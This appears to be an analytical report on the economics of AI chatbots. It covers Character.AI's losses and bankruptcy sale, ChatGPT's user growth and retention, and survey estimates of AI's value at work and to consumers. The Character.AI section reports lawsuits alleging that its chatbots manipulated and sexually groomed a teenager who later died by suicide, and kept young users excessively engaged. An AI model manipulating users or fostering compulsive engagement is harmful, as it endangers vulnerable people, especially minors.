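Character.AI offers a huge number of characters. A user describes a character, such as a detective or a patient listener, and a large language model replies in that role. The service is mostly free. In 2025 most of its revenue came from a $9.99 monthly subscription for extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Character.AI added advertising in the middle of that year.

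For each reply, the model processes the character's description and the recent conversation, then generates the answer piece by piece. Every message therefore costs the company money, whereas SmarterChild could resend a stored joke for almost nothing. A heavy user also costs more than a light one, even if neither pays.

### Two hours a day

In 2025 Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared the 80 minutes with 95 for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. In a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court in October 2026, Anand's successor, Colin Adams, put the audience at 12 million a month and the average at about 120 minutes a day (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

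If the two executives measured the same things, the number of users fell by 40% but total time fell by only 10%, from 1.6 billion minutes a day to 1.44 billion. Average time per user can rise simply because light users leave. The comparison is shaky, though, because Adams did not say whether the figures came from before or after the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats, as Rijo points out, and because press reports had put the average above two hours by September 2025. Even the lowest published figure, 75 minutes, is a lot of time to spend with one app.

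Other counts are less useful. Court papers mention about 163 million current and past users, only 7% of whom were active in a given month. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) wrote that over 180 million people visit the website each month, but that figure probably refers to visits, since it exceeds the company's count of everyone who had ever used it. None of these numbers measures cohort retention, and the average time spent per day could be long even if most newcomers left in their first week.

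Few Character.AI users paid for a subscription. About 139,000 people subscribed in December 2024, less than 0.7% of monthly users, according to the Chinese-language article *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026). By August 2026 subscriptions brought in $2.8 million a month, which at $9.99 each would be about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of 12 million users. The paying share had roughly tripled but was still far below Replika's. Age may explain part of the gap, since most of Character.AI's users in 2025 were in their twenties or younger, and many teenagers have no bank card.

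### From $1 billion to $32 million

Koebler (2026) recalls in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. In August 2024, Google rehired the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and licensed its technology. The deal valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion and paid out its early investors, who made money even though the company was bankrupt two years later. After the deal, Character.AI stopped developing its own models and adapted other companies' openly released models.

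That October, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell, who had killed himself after months of talking to its chatbots. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed him. More families sued, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

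Character.AI began restricting open-ended chats for under-18s in October 2025 and eventually ended them. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle lawsuits, including some over the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Kentucky sued the same month, and in August another lawsuit named the company, its founders and Google, according to the law firm Gibbs Mura.

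Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Disney, which a year earlier had demanded that the company stop using Disney characters, agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property but did not want the app. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the app in November and won the auction in December with a bid of just over $32 million, as Character.AI reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needed court approval, and the court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

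In 2025 the company looked for a buyer or new investors at a valuation of about $1 billion, 33 times its yearly revenue. The winning bid equals about six months of revenue at the August 2026 rate.

### Why it ran out of money

Adams's declaration allows a comparison of average revenue and cost per user. The computing and pay figures below are monthly averages for January to August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes them from 404 Media's account of the declaration. The revenue figures are for August.

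| Item | Per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $2.8 million | 23 cents |
| Advertising revenue | $2.5 million | 21 cents |
| Computing | $7.0 million | 58 cents |
| Salaries and benefits | $2.5 million | 21 cents |

Computing and pay cost $9.5 million a month, against revenue of $5.3 million, so Character.AI would have lost about $4.2 million a month even if it had spent nothing on lawyers, rent or marketing. This supports Koebler's reading of the court papers, that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Computing costs explain only part of the losses, though. The company was losing $8–9 million a month in August, and would still have lost $1–2 million with free computing.

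High engagement made the problem worse, because an extra hour of conversation brought in no more subscription revenue from a subscriber and only a few more advertisements from a free user. If all 12 million users had chatted for two hours every day, an hour of conversation would have cost about 1 cent in computing and earned about 0.7 cents. Many people surely didn't open the app every day, which would raise both figures but not change their ratio.

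The finances were improving, however. Computing costs had fallen from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million a month in 2025, and revenue had roughly doubled in a year from about $2.5 million a month in July 2025. Plenty of technology companies have lost more than this and survived because investors expected the gap to close. Bot Mutiny reports that Koebler compares the company with OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep raising money, and with Google and Meta, which can cover AI losses from advertising. The losses alone therefore don't explain why nobody would pay to keep Character.AI running.

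Adams's answer was that lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. The sale gives this explanation some support, though companies in bankruptcy have reason to blame outsiders. Before the auction, none of 28 possible buyers would take on the whole company, according to 杨. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November required a court order freeing it from liability for users' past conversations. With that protection on offer, bidding more than tripled the price, to $32 million. That is still only about 3% of $1 billion, so old lawsuits cannot account for most of the lost value. A new owner would still face weak revenue per user and the risk of new claims, and 40 state attorneys general had asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions to any sale.

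Losing staff seems to have mattered less. The founders' departure probably ended the company's chances of competing on model quality, but subscription revenue kept growing for two years afterwards. Disney hired Anand and about 65 employees shortly before the bankruptcy, leaving just over 20, according to 杨. By then the company was already in trouble, and many of those who quit had begun to doubt that it would survive, so their departures were largely a result of its decline.

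The effect of competition is hard to measure. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI can afford to give character chat away because it keeps people using their other products. Snapchat's My AI was an early example. According to the investment researchers at Contrary Research, 150 million people tried it in its first two months in 2023. They sent over 10 billion messages, or about 67 each. Free alternatives like this probably limited what Character.AI could charge. They may also have taken some of its users, but the audience shrank while the company was shutting out minors, adding advertising and moving to cheaper models, any of which could have driven people away. Only a small share of ChatGPT messages concern relationships, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is still a lot of conversation.

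Character.AI most likely depended on investors because it earned little revenue per user, and then lost them because of its legal exposure. It could have paid its lawyers if it had been making a healthy profit, and it might well have raised enough money to cover its losses for another year or two if it had not faced lawsuits.

### Companions after Character.AI

People kept paying for companion chatbots. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is $50 million a month, about ten times Character.AI's entire monthly revenue, including anything it earned on the web.

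Surveys also suggest that the habit is common among the young. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported in November 2026 that 33% of them had used AI as a companion. That figure measures adoption rather than how often people use AI companions, and frequent use can be much less common. In a 2025 American survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, but only 13% used one daily.

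How much good the habit does is less clear. A 2024 compilation of six studies, which Contrary Research quotes, found that AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others. Both findings can be right, since a conversation can make someone feel better that evening, and lonely people have more reason to look for one. Either explanation suggests that demand will continue.

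### What usage data could not show

Rare disasters don't show up in averages. Suppose one user in a million is seriously harmed and the family sues the company. With 20 million users, that makes 20 lawsuits, each of which could cost more than thousands of subscribers bring in. Those 20 cases would not visibly change the average time spent per day or the retention curve.

Heavy use by teenagers also improved the company's usage figures while increasing its legal risk. Two hours a day looked like loyalty to investors, but Garcia cited the same figure to the Senate as evidence that the company kept children "endlessly engaged" at the expense of their real relationships. The suit filed in August 2026 alleged that the product's design encouraged excessive use.

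Forecasters could have found the warning signs elsewhere. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risks to children. Character.AI reached its $1 billion valuation soon afterwards. Garcia's lawsuit was public for two years before the bankruptcy, and the age of the users was publicly known. Forecasters could have seen the danger by the end of 2024 if they had asked who was using the product, what the worst plausible harm to those users was, and who would have to pay for it.

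The cost would have been much harder to predict. No one could know how many families would sue, what they would settle for, or how far regulators would go. The effect of liability also depends on a company's resources. Google, a defendant in the same cases, also agreed to settle and could easily afford it. Character.AI had never made a profit, and the prospect of further claims was enough to put off the people whose money it needed.

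Under the terms of the sale, the buyer will not receive any account belonging to someone under 18. A year earlier, the company counted those accounts among the 20 million monthly users it advertised.

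## ChatGPT's users from 2022 to 2026 and how many stay

Character.AI reported 20 million monthly users at its peak. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users within a year of its release on 30 November 2022, and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI has published much less about how many users leave than about how many messages they send.

### From 100 million to 1.2 billion a week

Almost every count of ChatGPT's weekly users comes from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the first two anniversaries and for July 2025. Six of its seven authors work for OpenAI. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records the figure that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that October. The July 2026 count comes from company data obtained by The Information, which reported that ChatGPT was reaching one billion weekly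 users seven months later than OpenAI had planned. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* dates that report to 29 July. The September figure is from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Date | Weekly active users | Average gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | over 100 million | 8 million |
| November 2024 | almost 350 million | 21 million |
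| End of July 2025 | over 700 million | 44 million |
| 6 October 2025 | over 800 million | 45 million |
| 29 July 2026 | close to 1 billion | 21 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million |
| 2 November 2026 | 1.2 billion | none visible |

The first two rows count only logged-in users. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to visitors without an account in April 2024, and the July 2025 figure includes them, so a small part of that year's growth comes from a wider definition of a user. OpenAI identifies these visitors by browser cookies, so it counts someone who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in twice.

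The last jump is harder to interpret. Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, gave the November figure in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT had gone "from one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months". *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (新浪网, 2026), a fuller account in Chinese, places the interview at an OpenAI event in New York on 2 November and adds that Fry described the pace as 100 million new users every 30 days. But OpenAI had already claimed 1.2 billion five weeks earlier. Perhaps the 200 million arrived in August and September and growth then slowed, or perhaps rounding hides up to 100 million new users in October. The figure in the September announcement was also for "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include people who use OpenAI's other products.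 The total is probably about right, but forecasters shouldn't assume that ChatGPT is still gaining 100 million users a month.

Outside estimates support the size of ChatGPT's audience better than they support its growth. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* reported in June 2026 that Sensor Tower estimated the app had a billion monthly users. Earlier that year, a study by the marketing-software company Semrush found that ChatGPT's growth had "plateaued", according to Search Engine Land's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*. At about that time, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, up from 800 million the previous October. Semrush studied clicks from ChatGPT to other websites, and such data can easily miss growth in the app.

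### The dip of 2023

Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by about a fifth in the middle of 2023, according to Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. They fell by about 10% in June, 10% in July and 3% in August. The Washington Post reported that ChatGPT was losing users for the first time and that this was shaking faith in AI. Many commentators concluded that the novelty had worn off.

Others attributed the drop in website visits to schools and universities closing for the summer, and to the iPhone app OpenAI had released in May 2023, whose users were not counted as website visitors. ChatGPT still had more than 100 million weekly users that November, so the people who expected a collapse were wrong. However, the earliest users did send fewer messages as the year went on, according to OpenAI's own logs, which include app use.

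### What happened to the first users

Chatterji and colleagues had daily message counts for each consumer ChatGPT account from the product's launch until September 2025, and knew when each account was first active. The data covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not those for companies and schools. The researchers grouped accounts by the quarter in which the user signed up and plotted each group's messages, averaged over 90 days to smooth out short-term changes.

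Messages from the earliest group of users, who signed up by the end of March 2023, declined somewhat over 2023, began to grow again in late 2024, and had passed their earlier peak by mid-2025. Messages from later groups were growing too.

ChatGPT's users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later, almost six times as many. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*. Dividing messages by users gives roughly 16 messages a week per user in 2024 and 26 in 2025. Use per person fell at Ask Jeeves, whose audience grew by a third in 2001 while the average user's questions dropped from about 8 a month to 6. The trends can be compared but the levels can't, because a conversation takes more messages than a search takes questions.

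### Messages per user and retention

Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages per weekly active user rose steadily in every group. This average, like time per user at Character.AI, can rise when light users leave, so the increase does not show that people stay.

Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Of these, 800 send 2 messages a week and 200 send 20, for an average of 5.6. A year later, 600 of the light users have left and the other 400 people write as much as before. The average is now 11 messages a week, almost twice what it was, even though the product has lost 60% of its users.

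The total number of messages from a group is a better measure, because a person who leaves lowers it. In this example it falls from 5,600 to 4,400. Three things determine the total:

messages = people who signed up × share still active × messages per active user.

OpenAI published charts of total messages and of messages per active user, but not of retention, which can only be partly inferred from the other two. If the first group's total was falling in 2023 while each active user was sending more, the number of active users must have been falling faster than the total. By 2025 the first group was sending more messages than ever, but each active user was also sending many more, so there may well have been fewer active users than in early 2023.

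Later users may also behave differently from the first ones. In the months after the launch, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 that share had fallen to 48%, so the enthusiasts of 2023 had become a small part of a much broader group of users. People who signed up earlier have consistently sent more messages than those who signed up later.

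### Why use grew again

School terms explain some of the dip but little of the recovery. Requests for tutoring or teaching make up about 10% of messages, and users under 26 send nearly half of all messages from adults. But pupils went back to school in September 2023, and the first group's messages did not start to rise until late 2024. Total messages also grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, and comparing the same month in both years removes the effect of school holidays.

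Chatterji and colleagues credit both better models and users slowly finding new uses for what the models could already do. These are hard to separate because accounts get older as the models improve, but the timing points more to product changes. The first group's use fell for months, then began rising in the same period that OpenAI added web search and new models. If people had only needed time to learn, use should have grown from the beginning. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in the year to July 2025.

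New features can also attract people who had never tried ChatGPT or had stopped using it. In spring 2025, an image generator that could imitate the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki spread widely online. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman suggested the number of users had doubled in a few weeks. That was probably an exaggeration, since OpenAI had reported over 400 million weekly users in February and had only a little over 700 million at the end of July. But the feature did have a lasting effect. Requests involving images and other media jumped in April, then fell back and settled at about 7% of messages, compared with 2% a year earlier.

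"Better models" is also a loose term for what improved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a September 2026 interview that people who use ChatGPT only to replace a search engine may not feel the benefit of a smarter model, according to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*. Search or image generation may have mattered more to these users than better reasoning. A randomised comparison could settle the question, but OpenAI has not published one.

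### How many stay

OpenAI published newer figures in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The company sampled 0.1% of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed them until the end of May. Only people who joined by about the end of November could have reached six months, so the six-month result covers about six weeks of sign-ups.

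The number of tasks tried is cumulative, so it can't fall. The meaning of the 50% increase depends on how OpenAI counted people who stopped using ChatGPT. It excluded those who sent nothing in their first 28 days, but does not say whether someone who wrote for a month and then stopped counts as zero or is left out of the average. Suppose 1,000 people start by sending 10 messages a month each, and only 400 are still active after six months. If the other 600 count as zero, a 50% rise in the average means the group's monthly total has grown from 10,000 messages to 15,000, which would be excellent. If they are left out, the total has fallen to 6,000, which would be rather ordinary.

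Neither release gives retention after a month or a year. A research company could fill the gap by following the same phones over time and publishing how many of their owners kept opening ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. The outside figures in the press are mostly totals and market shares, which don't show whether the same people are coming back. Subscription records would help only a little, because just over 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid in early 2026, and people who pay are the most likely to stay.

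The size of ChatGPT's audience limits how many people can be leaving for good. Between July 2025 and July 2026 it grew from about 700 million weekly users to a billion, averaging about 850 million. The table shows how many first-time users ChatGPT would have needed for that growth at different rates of permanent loss.

| Users lost for good each week | Lost in the year | New users needed in the year |
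|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 2% | 0.9 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 1% | 0.4 billion | 0.7 billion |

If ChatGPT had lost 5% of its users each week, nearly a third of humanity would have had to try it for the first time in a single year, which is not believable. The true rate was probably 2% or less. The same reasoning doesn't work for smaller products, because an Alexa skill or a Messenger bot could lose nearly all its users each week and still find enough new people to replace them.

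The limit is loose. With a 2% weekly loss, only about 35% of the people using ChatGPT in one week would still be users a year later. The rate is an average over all users, so newcomers could be leaving much faster. People who stop using ChatGPT for the summer and return in the autumn don't count as lost.

### Work requests and the two OpenAI series

To find out what people were asking for, Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They excluded deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. A program removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages into categories, reading up to ten earlier messages for context. The researchers never saw the messages. The model's choices usually agreed with human judgements when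 they tested it on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%, or about 50 million messages a day. The share of work-related messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025.

OpenAI has since started a regular series, which it last updated on 26 October 2026. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) examined the new files and found the same trend at a different level.

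| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Work share, 2025 paper | 47% (June 2024) | 27% (June 2025) |
| Work share, revised series | 51.6% (July 2024) | 32.2% (September 2026) |
| Writing share, 2025 paper | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| Writing share, revised series | 34.1% (July 2024) | 21.4% (September 2026) |

Work's share of messages almost certainly didn't recover from 27% to 32.2% after June 2025, as joining the two series would suggest. The revised series starts nearly five points higher than the paper's, although their starting dates are only weeks apart. OpenAI raised its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months, which Rijo gives as the reason the old and new figures differ. A larger sample can't by itself explain a gap of that size, because with 300,000 messages chance would move the share by only about 0.2 points either way. The instructions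 for sorting messages are the same as in the paper, so the likelier causes are changes in which messages OpenAI drew or in the model that sorted them. Each series is usable for its own trend, and both show work's share falling.

In the paper's figures, work messages more than tripled in a year, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but their share of all messages fell because other messages grew eightfold.

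Some work has probably also moved to accounts and products that the series doesn't cover. In *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI warns that the data exclude company accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and so likely underrepresent business and technical use. OpenAI also said in its review of the first quarter of 2026 that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift away from work came mainly from existing users changing what they asked, not from new users with different interests. An employee who gets a company account and keeps the personal one for recipes would produce the same pattern, so it isn't clear evidence that people lost interest in using ChatGPT for work.

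Outside work, people now use ChatGPT for much more than typed questions. Fry said in the November interview that 250 million people a week used its voice features and that users made 1.5 billion images a week. He also put its "search-like" questions at about a fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI counts a question as search-like if it makes ChatGPT look something up on the web, and Southern (2026) noted in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that traffic data differs from OpenAI's estimate. Even a much smaller fraction would make ChatGPT a bigger challenge to Google than Ask Jeeves was at any time after 2001.

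### Users moving to rivals

In 2026 ChatGPT kept gaining users while losing market share. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, showing that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, was also growing quickly. In June 2026, *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's share had dropped below half for the first time. Apptopia's figure was already below half months earlier, so the two reports must use different measures. Both show ChatGPT losing share and Gemini gaining the most.

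The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) cites American press reports that competition had slowed ChatGPT's growth. That fits the slow growth between October 2025 and July 2026, but not the 200 million users ChatGPT apparently gained in the next two months.

ChatGPT can lose market share without losing users. OpenAI's weekly users grew 2.25-fold between February 2025 and early 2026, from about 400 million to 900 million. If its app grew at the same rate, Apptopia's shares imply that the whole market grew about 3.4-fold and that the rivals together grew sixfold. Most of that growth would have to come from people who were new to assistants or had added a second one. The estimate is rough because it combines OpenAI's count of all its users with Apptopia's estimate of app use.

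Forecasters therefore need to predict separately whether people will keep using assistants and whether they will keep using ChatGPT. Market shares help only with the second prediction. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini still uses an assistant, just as people who left Ask Jeeves for Google kept searching, but even perfect retention data from OpenAI would count that person as gone. Adding up the companies' user counts overstates the total, because anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice. A survey that asked the same people every few months whether they had used any assistant that week would avoid both errors.

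## What current assistants are worth to users and employers

Task value is how much more a user gains from completing a task with the product than from doing it the next best way. Researchers have estimated it by asking workers how much time assistants save, asking users what payment they would accept to go without them, and looking for effects on output, pay or profit. A survey that followed the same people over time would show whether they keep using assistants, but not how much they gain from them.

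Each method misses something. Reported time savings are guesses, and an hour saved is worth little if the worker spends it correcting the assistant's answer. The payment question covers private uses such as recipes and advice, but it leaves out benefits to a user's employer, and respondents don't have to act on their answers. Pay and profit figures reflect many other influences and leave out gains that go to others, such as customers. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same tool, competition may lower prices and leave profits unchanged.

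### Time saved at work

Much of the best American evidence on time savings comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run online every quarter. About 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 answer each round. They come from a commercial survey panel rather than a random sample, so the economists copy questions from the government's main labour survey and weight the answers to match it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. They treat this as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software.

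People who used generative AI for work in the past week also estimate how many extra hours they would have needed for the same work without it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming count non-users as saving no time and express the total time saved as a share of all workers' hours. The first three rows below come from the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The last row divides hours saved by the share of workers using AI, assuming that users work average hours.

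| | Around autumn 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Share of a user's own hours saved | 5.7% | 5.6% |

Based on the spring 2026 figures, the average user working a 40-hour week spent about 6.4 hours working with AI and saved about 2.2 hours. The assisted work would otherwise have taken about 8.7 hours, so AI cut the time by roughly a quarter. Across all workers, including non-users, the average saving was 53 minutes a week. Four in ten workers can use a tool that speeds up their tasks considerably without much time being saved overall, because those workers do most of their work without it.

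The last row also shows that almost all the growth in time saved came from new users. The average user saved about the same share of their hours in 2026 as in 2024, although the models had improved greatly. New users may be lighter users who pull the average down. A rise in someone's saving from 5 hours a week to 15 would also not change the result, because the survey's top answer is "more than 4" hours.

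That limit matters because a small group reports very large savings. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% of workers who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Even when each answer is counted at the bottom of its range, the savings add up to 2.4% of a 40-hour week, slightly more than in Bick and colleagues' survey.

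### Which tasks people use it for

Since August 2025, Bick and colleagues have also shown each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they do and which they use AI for. Adoption is highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61%) and preparing research reports (61%). Nobody in the sample used generative AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients. Among occupations, use ranges from 5% of animal caretakers to 87% of computer research scientists.

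Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers use generative AI, but no single task has an adoption rate above 70%. Many people don't use AI even though colleagues who do the same work use it.

They set out a simple formula for what this means for the economy. For each task, let *w* be its share of all work, *a* the share of workers doing it who use AI, and *g* the productivity gain for those users. Then

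total gain = sum of *w* × *a* × *g* over all tasks.

Suppose research reports were 1% of all work and AI made the people who used it 30% more productive at writing them. With 61% adoption, the gain to the whole economy would be 0.01 × 0.61 × 0.30, or about 0.18%. Getting the remaining 39% to use it would add only another 0.12%. For a large total gain, AI would have to help with many such tasks, and it now helps with few parts of jobs such as nursing or cleaning.

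According to the formula, future gains could come from a rise in *a*. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people who do one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. This suggests that part of learning to use AI only has to be done once, in which case *a* should keep rising for some time even if the models don't improve.

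### Why the surveys disagree

Published adoption rates for late 2026 range from about a sixth to over half, largely because they measure different things. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work, and *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports its third-quarter results. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the national figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data from Ramp, a company-card provider whose customers may be keener on new software than most firms.

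| Who counts as a user | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% | Kemp |
| Workers who use AI for work at least monthly | Summer 2026 | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | Spring 2026 | 39% | St. Louis Fed |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% | Kemp |
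| Businesses that paid for AI | September 2026 | over half | St. Louis Fed |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |

Accounting for frequency of use removes much of the spread among the worker surveys, but some disagreement remains. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports 28% weekly use from a different Gallup study, well below the 39% in the table. That study ran for two years, so some of its answers may be old.

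The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a monitor last updated on 18 November 2026, compares several data series on AI adoption. Two measures of use at work, from Gallup and from Bick and colleagues, kept rising towards 50%. A third, by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, fell. The lab doesn't explain the fall, and since the other two measures rose, it could easily reflect a change in who answered the survey. Forecasters who saw only Hartley's series might have concluded that people were giving up on AI at work.

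The monitor also shows that nearly 90% of people who use generative AI, at work or at home, use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. In Gallup's figures for work alone, about three in ten users use it daily. Most users seem to use it regularly but not for long, which fits the small average savings.

Surveys of firms give very different figures for AI use. At the end of 2025, the Census figure was 18% of firms using AI, while another survey implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to differences in who is counted. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and large firms are more likely to use AI.

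Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between the Census Bureau's estimate that about 23% of firms use AI and the 78% found in a survey of senior executives. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Weighting the Census rates by employment raises the national figure to about 34%. Even if every firm with at least 250 employees had answered yes, the weighted rate would be only about 68%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that they are using AI.

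A change in a survey's wording can also make adoption appear to grow when it hasn't. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the share saying yes then jumped from about 10% to 18%. So about eight points of the rise from 5% in 2024 to a quarter in 2026 came mostly from the new question. Under the broader wording, use still rose fast, from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months. The next figures may not be comparable either, because since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", following an executive order.

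### The price of a month without AI

Most people pay nothing for an assistant, so its price is a poor measure of its value. Economists instead estimate *consumer surplus*, the benefit users get beyond what they pay. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained roughly $97 billion in surplus from generative AI in 2024. Its suppliers earned about $7 billion from it in the United States that year.

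Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* estimates that AI tools are worth $97 billion a year to their users. Each user chose between keeping the tools and giving them all up for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum of money. Of those offered $1, 56% kept the tools, compared with 42% at $20 and 12% at $400. The shares at each price form a demand curve, and the area under it gives an average value of $98 per user per month. Multiplying that by 82.3 million users and 12 months gives the annual total.

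The date of the $98 average is uncertain. Collis says the survey took place at the end of 2024. But *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives the same average for a survey in July 2025, and mentions only a small survey from December 2024, in which the median user would have accepted 52 cents. The estimate for 2024 is therefore less reliable than the later ones.

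In their newer surveys, the average monthly value per user rose to $124.50 in March 2026 and the estimated number of users to 115 million, for an annual surplus of $172 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so that last increase came entirely from having more users.

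The average of $124.50 is far above the median, which was about $11 in March 2026, so half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11 or less. But 12% refused even the highest offer, $500. The calculation values their access at $500 each, which accounts for $60 of the average. About an eighth of users account for nearly half of the estimated benefit, much as 9% of workers account for over half of the time saved.

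These totals could be too high or too low. Nobody in the 2026 surveys was paid to stop using AI, and people who fill in online surveys may like AI more than others do. But users who refused $500 might have wanted much more. In an earlier study of Facebook, Collis and colleagues found valuations 3.5 times as high when the offer was real. The change over time is more reliable than the level, because any bias probably affected each survey similarly.

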